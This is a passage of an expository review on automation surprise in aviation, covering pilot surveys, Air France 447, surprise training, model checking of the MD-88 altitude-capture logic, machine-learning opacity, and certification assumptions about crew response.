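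The third case is a wrong belief that nobody discovers. Rankin and colleagues describe a first officer who saw a fuel imbalance warning and decided the aircraft was leaking fuel. The captain agreed, and the fuel leak checklist led them to shut down a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged valve between the fuel tanks. The warning may have surprised them, but their mistaken belief never led to a second surprise because they saw nothing that contradicted it.

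De Boer and Dekker treat discovery as part of an automation surprise, which would exclude errors the crew never notice. For safety assessment, it makes more sense to include any event in which the automation acts against the user's expectation, because the crew have no chance to recover from an event they don't notice. A wrong belief is only a hazard until the automation acts against it. The choice of definition affects the evidence on frequency, because pilots can report only the surprises they noticed.

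### How often surprises happen

Sarter and Woods based their account on pilot surveys and simulator studies that began in the early 1990s. For a study published in 1994, they had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737 through tasks chosen to test their understanding of the flight management system. Most of the pilots' difficulties involved losing track of the active mode or not knowing how the modes worked together.

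In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight that included difficult automation events. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indications of the automation's state. They often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice automatic mode changes. Some looked at a mode label without working out what it meant for the flight path, so looking more often would not have been enough.

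The researchers had built difficult events into these flights, so the results show how surprises arise but not how common they are. Woods and Sarter described the evidence as a funnel. Problems between crew and automation show up readily in full simulations. They occur occasionally in normal operations, usually without significant consequences, and contribute to a small number of accidents.

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year in routine flying. The typical respondent flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per 110 flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, and only one respondent reported damage. The researchers estimated that each pilot has an event serious enough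 to report once every one to three years.

Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. De Boer and Hurts concluded that surprises reflect the complexity of systems and interfaces more than cognitive errors. The results for experience and long duty periods suggest that the individual pilot's state also matters.

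The pilots volunteered for the survey and answered from memory. Those with a memorable surprise to report may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the estimate, while surprises that pilots forgot or never noticed would lower it. The estimate is good enough to show that automation surprise is a normal part of airline flying, but not to compare airlines or aircraft types.

More recent counts use the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential database run by NASA. In *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, Sharma and Ganuthula (2026) searched 38,655 reports from 2012 to 2022 for words such as "startled", "surprised", "froze" and "overwhelmed". They found these words in 2,642 reports (6.8%), or 2.7% with a stricter word list. Loss of aircraft control appeared in 7.1% of the flagged reports and 3.0% of the others.

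These figures cover all surprises, not only those involving automation. Reporting is voluntary, and the database does not record how many flights passed without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate per flight from the percentages. The figures also do not show that surprise caused the loss of control, because losing control is itself surprising.

The same database is more useful for finding out what surprises pilots. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed reports of unexpected automation behaviour and described three kinds of case, in which the automation alerts the crew to an anomaly, moves the controls unexpectedly or disconnects. Research on modes mostly concerns unexpected control movements, so it may not explain all three.

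### Is the problem in the pilot or in the system?

Researchers disagree about why crews misunderstand what their automation is doing. Some focus on what the individual pilot knows and monitors, while others focus on how people and machines together make sense of events.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published an influential version of the individual account in 2010. In their account, operators come to trust automation that nearly always works, and they start to check it less. As long as nothing contradicts this trust, they have no reason to check more, and the habit grows into what Parasuraman and Manzey called learned carelessness. When the automation gets something wrong, operators overlook the evidence or look at it without taking it in.

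This fits the eye-tracking results well. There is also evidence that pilots don't know enough about their automated systems. In a 2013 report for the FAA, cited by Rankin and colleagues, a working group judged that this was a factor in more than a third of the accidents and serious incidents it examined. The obvious remedies are to teach pilots more about their systems, have them practise flying by hand and train them to monitor more carefully.

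In the sensemaking account, people understand events through a frame, a mental structure that links what they observe and shapes what they expect and where they look. When an observation doesn't fit, they may explain it away, extend the frame or search for a new one. Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots, 14 of them instructors or examiners, and analysed 48 surprises the pilots described.

The pilots' most common difficulty was having too much information or conflicting information. During one descent, the crew got a warning that their airspeed sensors disagreed, but all their airspeed displays showed the same speed. They then got a message that the wind shear warning system had failed, after which the autothrottle added power and the aircraft began to climb. The captain spent three or four minutes trying to explain all this and found no checklist that fitted, then disconnected the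 automation and flew by hand. The crew regained control without having found an explanation.

A pilot's ability to make sense of events depends on the displays, the procedures and the other pilot, as well as on the pilot's own knowledge. Woods and Sarter therefore described automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between crews and automation. They wanted simpler modes, and displays that show mode changes, indicate what will happen next and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance. They doubted that telling pilots to look closely at mode labels or call out changes would help much, although many airlines require these callouts.

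In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) also looks for causes in culture and legacy systems, meaning old equipment kept in newer designs. He describes an accident in which no training, written guidance or likely experience would have protected the crew. Studying the manuals more does not help if they omit the necessary information, as they did for pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX.

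De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to test the two accounts. They derived predictions from Parasuraman and Manzey's model and from Rankin and colleagues' sensemaking model, then compared the predictions with what 180 pilots said about their latest surprise.

| Question | Individual account | Sensemaking account | Pilots' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% rated the loss at 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 6 |
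| Who noticed the surprise? | An alerting system or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% through an alert and 5% through the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation in context | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% wrong manual input and 19% lack of system knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted better on all three points. However, each result has a weakness. Parasuraman and Manzey said only that one bad experience may reduce trust considerably, and 41% of pilots did report some reduction. On the second question, the survey asked pilots about the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which is likely to make them recall surprises they noticed themselves.

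The third result is the weakest. De Boer and Dekker interpreted "system malfunction" as a misunderstanding by the pilot, because certified aircraft systems rarely break. This is plausible, but they did not check it against records of the events. They also reported that only 12% of answers mentioned too much trust, but that is a share of the 315 causes that pilots named, whereas the 63% is a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, too much trust accounts for 21% (38 of 180). If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, then pilots named too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

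Even clear evidence linking surprises to lack of knowledge would not have distinguished between the accounts, because a gap in a pilot's knowledge also fits the individual account. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reported data. Their survey suggests that over-trust does not cause most everyday surprises, although complacent pilots may not recognise their own complacency.

Different explanations of automation surprise imply different fixes. Dekker (2023) examined the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam, in which a faulty altimeter reading led the autothrottle to reduce power to idle during the approach. The captain was an instructor with nearly 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737, and the airline's training at least matched the industry standard, so more of the same training seems unlikely to prevent such an accident. But Dekker also criticised the industry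 standard for not giving crews an adequate mental model of the automation, which suggests that better training could still help.

An automation surprise can be explained in terms of the individual pilot without blaming them. Parasuraman and Manzey reported that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. If so, designers should expect even good pilots to monitor reliable automation imperfectly, and should design displays accordingly.

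### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning the air no longer flowed smoothly enough over the wings to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall aloud. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

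The disconnection was an automation surprise, but it did not follow the course that Woods and Sarter described. The crew had not seriously misunderstood the automation beforehand, and a warning alerted them at once that the autopilot was off. They lost their understanding of the situation after the surprise.

The individual account implies that a crew who had relied on automation for hours would be slow to take over and short of practice. The pilot flying took the controls immediately, so over-trust in the autopilot doesn't explain the next four minutes. Lack of practice fits better, because the two copilots, who were alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected, had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The remedy on this account is to give crews that training, along with practice in recognising and recovering from a stall.

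The sensemaking account predicts that a crew with conflicting information will struggle to find a frame that fits, and may misread further information because of the frame they already have. This crew had plenty of conflicting information. When the measured airspeed became very low, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The flight director, which shows pilots what pitch and roll to fly, also disappeared and returned several times, sometimes with a nose-up command. On this account, displays and warnings should be more consistent, and crews should train with ambiguous problems.

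The French investigators drew on both accounts. They recommended more training in manual flying and stalls. They also asked regulators to review the stall warning and flight director, and to consider an angle-of-attack display, which would show how close the wings are to stalling. Landman quotes their finding that startle played a major role in destabilising the flight path and in how the two pilots understood the situation. The investigators also criticised training exercises as repetitive and well known to crews, and warned that such training leaves crews unprepared for a "fundamental surprise".

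Some pilots Rankin and colleagues interviewed warned against taking manual control too quickly, and the researchers mention Air France 447 as an accident in which this was an issue. However, that crew had to fly by hand because the autopilot disconnected without their choosing it. The useful advice would have been to make small inputs and hold a known pitch and power setting while they worked out what had happened.

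A single accident isn't enough to decide between the accounts, especially after the fact. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, review experiments showing that people who know the outcome of a decision judge it more harshly and overestimate how much the decision-maker could have known. They recommend asking why an action made sense to the people involved, given their goals and what they knew. This guards well against hindsight bias, but an investigator can construct a reason for almost any action afterwards, so the sensemaking account needs predictions that could turn out wrong.

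### Training for surprise

The Air France 447 crash led regulators to add startle and surprise to pilot training. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a model that separates the two and explains how they affect performance. In the model, a pilot continually perceives, interprets and acts, guided by an active mental frame. A threatening stimulus can trigger startle and stress very quickly. Surprise occurs when what the pilot observes does not match the frame, and the pilot then has to make an effort to adapt or replace it. Stress makes this harder because it draws attention to the most noticeable stimuli and takes up working memory.

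In the model, the frame is in the pilot's mind, as it would be in the individual account, but poor displays can make it harder to change. The model implies that pilots may struggle with a surprise even if they stay calm.

Landman tested parts of the model in a simulator. Twenty pilots received refresher training in stall recovery and then faced one stall they expected and one they did not. They followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the stall was unexpected. The procedure calls for lowering the nose before levelling the wings, but none of the pilots waited to level the wings, whether or not they expected the stall.

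In two other experiments, Landman misled non-pilots about which way their aircraft was banking, then asked them to level it using the instruments. They sometimes turned the wrong way, and did so too quickly for startle or stress to be the likely cause. Their expectation had affected how they read the display.

If frames matter this much, pilots should benefit from practising with problems they can't predict. Landman had ten pilots train on varied scenarios in mixed order, with little information beforehand. Another ten practised the same responses in a predictable order and always knew what was coming. When both groups faced a new problem, the first group was more likely to apply what it had learned and made more successful landings. The groups were small, but the comparison directly addresses the investigators' complaint about repetitive exercises.

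A checklist for handling surprise had mixed results in a test with 24 pilots. Twelve learned to relax deliberately, call out the basic flight data, outline the problem and then make a plan, while the other twelve trained without the checklist. In four surprising scenarios, the checklist group planned ahead better but responded worse at first because they tended to start the checklist too early. A pilot who needs to lower the nose immediately should do so before starting the checklist.

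An airline tried a simpler method. To keep pilots from acting hastily, it taught them to turn their head slowly from the side window, across the instruments and towards the other pilot. Very few used the method in the simulator scenario that followed, and the pilots had a low opinion of it. They had received less explanation and practice than the pilots who learned the checklist, so the poor result may be due to the teaching as much as the method.

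Newer evidence complicates the emphasis on surprise by suggesting that startle may do more immediate harm. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight scenarios in a simulated light aircraft while pressing a button to show whether numbers they heard were odd or even. Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly in the 28 seconds after each event, but surprise had no significant association with their speed. However, the experiment measured performance on a side task, and the events included a lightning strike, shifting cargo and an engine failure, so it provides little evidence about how long a pilot might hold a wrong belief about an autopilot.

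Airlines also have little time for such training. Landman puts recurrent training at about 16 hours in the simulator and eight hours of theory a year, half of it spent on tests. Airlines need to standardise much of the rest, and pilots tell each other what to expect, so a scenario can stop being surprising soon after an airline introduces it.

Training pilots in sensemaking has also proved difficult. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, gave 14 Airbus crews an ambiguous problem that combined managing the aircraft's energy with a diversion in bad weather. Three crews had no special preparation, seven learned a problem-solving strategy, and four learned the strategy and had a display of possible risks. The training alone did not produce the intended behaviour and sometimes had the opposite effect, but crews with the display did more to prepare for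 things that might go wrong. Because the groups were so small, the result only tentatively supports changing what pilots can see as well as how they train.

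## How opaque automation produces surprises

Pilots can train for surprises, but having fewer would be better. Many arise because automation is opaque, meaning that its users cannot work out from the displays and their training what state it is in, why it is doing what it is doing or what it will do next. An autopilot can be opaque to pilots even if its manufacturer could list every rule it follows. If a system uses machine learning, even its developers may not be able to list its rules.

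### Acting alone and showing little

Opacity matters most when automation changes what the aircraft is doing without a new command from the pilot. Researchers call a mode change that the automation makes by itself, such as the switch to altitude capture, an "indirect mode change". Pilots want most of these changes, but a pilot who misses one may turn a knob and get a result they didn't expect.

In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani illustrate the problem with a vehicle gearbox. The driver uses a lever to choose low, medium or high speed, and within each speed the gearbox shifts automatically between two or three internal settings. Pushing the lever up from either of the first two low settings selects medium, but pushing it up from the third selects high. If the display shows only "low", the driver can't predict which speed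 the lever will select.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation did something unexpected. In one event, a pilot takes off towards a hill, engages the autopilot and presses the button for a turn, but the aircraft keeps flying straight ahead because the autopilot does not accept the turn until the aircraft has climbed to a certain altitude. On most aircraft, the crew cannot see or change that altitude.

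The mode labels that Woods and Sarter studied mainly showed what the automation was doing at that moment, though better displays could help. They distinguish between available data and an observable system, where observability depends on how much mental work it takes to get meaning from the data. Any pilot who looks can see the label "ALT CAP" (altitude capture), but the pilot must know the autopilot's logic to work out that "touching this wheel will cancel the level-off." Labels can also mislead by looking alike. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports that researchers found similar labels for modes that produced very different flight paths.

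Woods and Sarter's example of a good display is the moving map, which shows the route ahead so that a crew can spot a wrong turn before the aircraft makes it. They thought an equivalent for climbs and descents would be much harder to design. The flight management computer may calculate that the aircraft will miss an altitude restriction but not show the crew the calculation. According to Mauro and colleagues, it sometimes displays a message when this happens, but not always.

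Designers sometimes intend automation to go unnoticed. Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX feel and pitch like the previous 737. A function that makes an aircraft feel familiar gives pilots little chance to learn about it before it goes wrong. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes two fatal accidents in which crews could not overcome the effects of MCAS.

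### Comparing the machine with the user's model

In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method engineers can use to check whether a display is adequate. It compares what a machine can do with what its user has reason to expect.

The analyst first writes a machine model, which lists the machine's states and the events that move it between them. Users trigger some of these events, and others happen automatically. The analyst then defines the task by grouping the states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart. For example, the driver must distinguish low, medium and high, but not the internal settings within each.

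The interface can show an event individually, show it under a label shared with other events, or hide it. The user model is a second, simpler machine that represents what the manual and training lead the user to expect after each visible event.

The analyst starts both models together. Suppose the machine is in state q and the user model is in state p. A visible event moves both, from the pair (q, p) to a new pair (q′, p′). A hidden event moves only the machine, giving (q′, p). The analyst follows every possible sequence of events to find every pair that can occur, and looks for three kinds of problem.

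| Problem | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error state | The user model indicates a different class from the one the machine is in | The driver's model indicates medium, but the gearbox is in high |
| Blocking state | The machine can make a visible change that the user model does not include | An autopilot changes to a mode that the manual never mentions |
| Augmenting state | The user model includes a change that the machine will not make | A pilot commands a turn just after take-off, but the aircraft flies straight on |

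An interface is adequate for a task if none of these can occur. In particular, after any sequence of events the user could have seen, all the states the machine might be in must belong to the same class. If they don't, paying closer attention won't help, because the user lacks the necessary information. The same interface may still be adequate for a less demanding task.

An interface can be adequate without showing every internal state of the machine. For the gearbox, Heymann and Degani consider splitting "low" into two displayed modes, depending on where an up-shift would lead. The driver would then follow four modes instead of the gearbox's eight internal states. They look for the smallest interface that gives the user enough information, because each additional state gives the user more to learn and track. The analysis covers only what information the user gets, so it would not catch a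 label that is too small to read.

### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. In a 1995 paper, Everett Palmer of NASA described one of the altitude deviations that occurred. The computer scientist John Rushby later used it to demonstrate a way of finding such problems automatically. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes the sequence of events in detail.

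The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The MD-88's autopilot could climb at a chosen vertical speed or at whatever rate would hold a chosen airspeed. Neither mode limited the altitude. The limit came from a separate setting, the armed altitude, which took effect when the captain entered 5,000 feet. Near that altitude, the autopilot would switch to capture mode to level off smoothly, and the switch would disarm the altitude.

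| Event | Pitch mode | Altitude armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | What the pilot has reason to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | It will level off |
| Passing 4,000 feet, the captain selects airspeed mode | Airspeed | Yes | Yes | It will level off |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot starts the capture | Capture | No | Yes | It will level off |
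| A tenth of a second later, the captain sets about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | No | **No** | It will level off |
| The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Vertical speed | No | **No** | The altimeter now shows that something is wrong |

"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, then pressed altitude hold and switched off the autothrottle. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, using up half of the usual 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The captain was wrong about the cause, because the altitude had armed and the autopilot had later disarmed it.

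Earlier in the climb, the captain could have turned the same wheel without affecting the level-off. The only sign that this had changed was a window on the flight mode annunciator that had gone from "ALT" to blank. It had been blank for a tenth of a second when the captain turned the wheel, so nobody could have read it in time. At 4,000 feet per minute, the last 1,000 feet take about 15 seconds, which was long enough for the crew to notice a clear warning that the aircraft would no longer level off, but a blank window was easy to overlook.

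Mauro and colleagues gave 89 pilots a similar problem. Just as the aircraft begins to capture its altitude, a controller assigns a lower altitude that the aircraft has already passed. The pilot sets the new altitude, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. About half the pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable, while 42% gave no acceptable explanation.

### Finding the mismatch automatically

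Rushby used model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated condition always holds. He described the autopilot with two variables, its pitch mode and whether the altitude was armed, and used a third to record whether the pilot expected the aircraft to level off. In this simple user model, an armed altitude stays in force until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it.

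The condition was that the pilot should expect a level-off exactly when the altitude is armed or the autopilot is in capture mode. In 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer, the program found that arming the altitude, getting near it and then selecting vertical speed violated this condition. The captain took the same steps but also changed to airspeed mode, which was not needed to produce the violation.

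Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, show the same mismatch in diagrams. They merge the two autopilot states that lead to a level-off to match the single state in the user model. Selecting vertical speed or airspeed can lead out of the merged state in the autopilot's diagram, but the user model has no such path.

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the flaw by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping the altitude armed until the autopilot was holding it. A pilot could then change the vertical speed during a capture without losing the limit on the climb. When Rushby added this change to the model, the program found another mismatch. Pressing altitude hold partway through the climb would now disarm the selected altitude, contrary to the user model.

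Rushby changed altitude hold so that it only suspended the armed altitude. The program then found a third mismatch. If the pilot pressed the arming button again during a capture, the altitude would disarm but the aircraft would still level off. Finally, Rushby made the autopilot ignore that button during a capture. The program then checked all seven reachable states and found no error.

Rushby chose the last change for simplicity and acknowledged that the best solution was not obvious. In the program, the rule that makes the autopilot ignore the button makes the user model ignore it too, so the check passes only if pilots know that the button does nothing during a capture. That requires knowing about capture mode, which the original user model left out. A pilot who doesn't know could press the button and wrongly expect to cancel the level-off, which is an augmenting state. Leveson and Palmer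 also cautioned that their own remedy might make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between pitch modes.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the program flip the pilot's expectation at any time. This produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that showed whether the altitude was armed, and had the modelled pilot check it before every action. With the earlier design changes still in place, the modelled pilot's expectation was correct after each action. The eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 crews showed that real pilots are less dependable.

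Model checking complements simulator trials. A test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than a few lines of code do, but trials can cover only a small fraction of what might happen. A model checker covers every possibility in its model, but the model leaves a lot out. Rushby's model has no actual altitudes or speeds, so it can't be used to check whether a fast-climbing aircraft has room to level off. Rushby also did not know whether the model accurately represented the real autopilot. Model checking can reveal a design flaw that could surprise pilots, but engineers still have to check whether the aircraft has the same flaw and whether it is likely to catch pilots out.

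Possible remedies include changing crew procedures as well as the autopilot. Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, used the same program to explore changes to both the procedures and the mode logic. A new procedure is cheaper to introduce on an existing fleet, but the crew must remember it at the right moment.

### What machine learning changes

The MD-88's autopilot was opaque because it followed rules that the display didn't show and the pilot probably didn't know, although its engineers could have supplied them. Aviation Today reports that the training material for another airliner, the MD-11, documented fewer than half of the rules that researchers identified. Woods and Sarter found that airlines taught "basic" modes, which varied between airlines, and left pilots to learn the rest in service. Manufacturers and airlines could have filled these gaps with enough effort.

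With a learned system, there may be no short list of modes or rules to teach. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a small neural network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The network receives six numbers, including the aircraft's position and heading, and chooses whether to turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or continue straight. Even for a task this simple, the network's behaviour depends on more than 17,000 learned numbers, and no single one amounts to a rule such as "turn away ten miles before the zone".

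### Opaque to whom?

Developers and end users face different kinds of opacity. The developers of a neural network can inspect all its numbers and run it millions of times, but they may be unable to summarise its behaviour in rules. A controller sees the network's output only in situations that come up at work, and has no time to experiment. By contrast, an engineer could explain the MD-88 logic that surprised the captain.

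According to Mehmeti and colleagues, EASA distinguishes between explainability for developers, for end users during operation, and for those who govern and maintain the system afterwards. Information useful to one group may be useless to another. Mehmeti and colleagues calculated how sensitive their network's highest-scoring option was to each input. The no-fly zone's coordinates mattered most when the aircraft was close to the zone, and the target mattered most on the final stretch. A developer could use a chart of these sensitivities to spot a network that relies on the wrong input, but a controller could not use it to tell whether the aircraft was about to turn.

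Making a system clearer to its developers can still help end users indirectly, if the developers use what they learn to fix the system or improve training. But it doesn't make the system more observable in the cockpit or control room.

### Similar inputs, different outputs

A learned system can give different advice in two situations that look almost the same to the user. Conventional automation can do this too. If the captain of the MD-88 had turned the wheel a fifth of a second earlier, the altitude would still have been armed and the autopilot could have captured it normally. But with conventional automation, an engineer can say exactly where the behavior changes and why, so airlines can teach it and designers can show it on a display.

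A neural network's decision boundaries depend on its training and may not match any distinction a pilot or controller would recognise. Once a network stops learning, it can give the same output for identical inputs, but no two traffic situations are exactly alike. Its user may therefore see the advice change without being able to tell which difference between the situations caused the change.

### Leaving the operational design domain

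Developers of a machine-learning component specify its operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions within which its performance is assured. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The ODD covers aircraft within 1,500 feet of each other vertically, climbing or descending at up to 3,200 feet per minute, in the last 60 seconds before their closest approach.

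If the other aircraft climbs at 3,500 feet per minute, VerticalCAS might still produce advice, even good advice, but the tests of its ODD would no longer support it. The no-fly-zone network could have a similar problem. Mehmeti and colleagues describe a zone that is always in the middle of the grid, so the training they describe doesn't show that the network would avoid a zone elsewhere.

For the user, leaving the operational design domain is much like an indirect mode change. The system's performance is no longer assured, and nobody commanded the change. If the user's task includes knowing whether performance is assured, a display that looks the same in both conditions leads to an error state. The change can be harder to reveal than a mode change on a conventional autopilot, because nothing inside the network has to switch. The display can show it only if designers add something that monitors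 the operating conditions and alerts the user.

Even inside the ODD, developers can't check a network the way Rushby checked seven states. EASA's guidance asks them to show that their test data cover the whole ODD. Stefani and colleagues do this by dividing each variable into small ranges and checking every relevant combination. For VerticalCAS, four of the five variables already give about 6.1 million combinations. The researchers cut the number to check by roughly 60%, mainly by excluding combinations that are physically impossible or not critical to safety.

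A combination counts as covered once one test falls within it, so the network could still give bad advice elsewhere in the same small range. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary for a safety argument but does not guarantee correct behaviour.

Formal methods can verify some neural networks across whole ranges of inputs, rather than only at sampled points. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in this way. But such a proof covers only the machine. An analyst looking for surprises also needs a user model, and can't get one from a manual if nobody knows how to summarise the network's behaviour.

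Rushby argues that a system may be too complex for people to operate reliably if even the simplest adequate user model needs many states. Developers of a learned system could apply this idea by asking how accurately a pilot could predict its actions using rules short enough to teach. If those predictions would be poor, the developers could surround the network with conventional logic that limits when it can act and what it can recommend, then check that logic as Rushby checked the autopilot. The network's choices within those limits might still surprise the user, but the limits would be easier to learn.

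### When an update changes what users know

Users also learn from experience what to expect of a system, and an update can make those expectations wrong. When a manufacturer changes one rule in a conventional autopilot, it can tell pilots which rule it changed, although the change may have side effects, as Leveson and Palmer's remedy did. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in many situations at once, including some the developers did not mean to affect.

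In experiments published in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI to be more accurate could make people and the AI perform worse together. This happened when the new version made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. Air traffic controllers who have used the old version for years may have the most to unlearn. Their employer therefore needs to know where a new version behaves differently, as well as whether it performs better overall.

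### Does opacity cause surprise?

The MD-88 case seems to be evidence against blaming opacity, because the logic was so simple that Rushby needed only two variables to describe the relevant part of the autopilot. In the survey by Mauro and colleagues, the automation was also working properly, yet many pilots could not explain what it did.

| Event | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
| --- | --- |
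| The aircraft overshoots the runway's radio beam after a sharp turn | 83% |
| The aircraft fails to level off after a change of clearance | 49% |
| The aircraft does not turn just after take-off | 48% |
| The aircraft does not join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| The aircraft misses an altitude restriction on descent | 21% |

Pilots' rank, flight hours and source of automation training did not predict how well they explained the events. Pilots found the overshoot easiest to explain, and a person flying by hand could overshoot for the same reasons. Pilots did worst on the last two events, which depended on data and calculations hidden in the flight management computer. Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as automation becomes more complex. That is plausible, but they used their own judgement to rank the events by complexity, and there were only five events.

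These results suggest that even simple logic can be opaque to the people who use it. A rule in an engineering document doesn't help a pilot who has never learned it and can't see when the automation is applying it. But if every wrong expectation counted as evidence of opacity, the claim that opacity causes surprise would be true by definition. A fairer test is whether automation also surprises people who have the information they need.

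Even a transparent system can sometimes surprise pilots, because people forget, look away and run out of time. The Dutch pilot whose aircraft turned back towards the start of an approach knew why it happened and was still briefly surprised. Most pilots in the survey could explain the overshoot on paper, but they might not have predicted it in flight while preparing to land.

An opaque system can still be predictable. Few pilots could calculate how a modern airliner's computers turn control stick inputs into movements of the control surfaces, but they don't need to if the aircraft responds consistently. Similarly, a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image need not surprise pilots if it reliably marks the runway they can also see.

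In the survey, pilots who rated the flight management system as more predictable gave better explanations. Pilots who understand a system may find it more predictable, so this result doesn't show that predictability improves understanding.

Automation therefore causes surprise more directly when users cannot tell what it will do next than when they cannot tell why. Understanding its reasons matters more after a surprise, because the user has to decide whether to trust the automation again. The MD-88's captain could see that the aircraft had not levelled off, but blamed the wrong cause. A pilot who believed that the altitude had never armed might arm it more carefully next time and still have the same problem.

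Predictability alone also doesn't reliably prevent surprises, because users learn what to expect mostly from ordinary flights. A system can behave consistently for years and then surprise them in conditions they have never met. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches the target or fails to. For a learned system, developers can usually explain the first three, but they may be able to explain the fourth only for situations they have tested.

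## What equipment safety assessments assume about the pilot

Some equipment failures are dangerous only if pilots don't deal with them quickly. A manufacturer assessing a new aircraft system therefore has to predict what pilots will do, and an optimistic prediction lets it build a less robust system. Boeing made such a prediction about a function of the 737 MAX, but crews did not respond as it had assumed, and 346 people died in two crashes.

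These assessments belong to aircraft certification, which is separate from an air traffic provider's assessment of its functional system.

### How certification classifies failures

In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large aircraft covers equipment failures. EASA's equivalent is CS 25.1309. The principle behind both is that the worse a failure's effects would be, the less likely it must be. The manufacturer lists the ways each function could go wrong and classifies each one by severity, a process known as a functional hazard assessment. Engineers commonly use these limits:

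| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to do their tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

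A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A function can therefore depend on one sensor if the worst result of that sensor failing is classed as "major", but not if it is classed as "catastrophic".

FAA and EASA guidance lets manufacturers take credit for the crew's response, as long as it doesn't require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks. Suppose a fault pushes the nose down. If nobody responds, the aircraft crashes, which is catastrophic. If the crew can be relied on to stop it within a few seconds, the result is a brief disturbance and some extra work, so the manufacturer may classify the fault as major. The rules then allow the fault to be 10,000 times as likely and to result from a single failure.

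### The steps in an assumed response

To justify the lower class, the manufacturer has to assume that the crew will notice the problem, identify the fault, select the right procedure and act in time. It also has to assume that the procedure will still work when they carry it out.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and would destroy the aircraft unless the crew responded correctly. To keep the overall risk within the catastrophic limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts. If each of the four steps succeeded 95% of the time when the earlier ones had succeeded, crews would deal with the fault only 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power).

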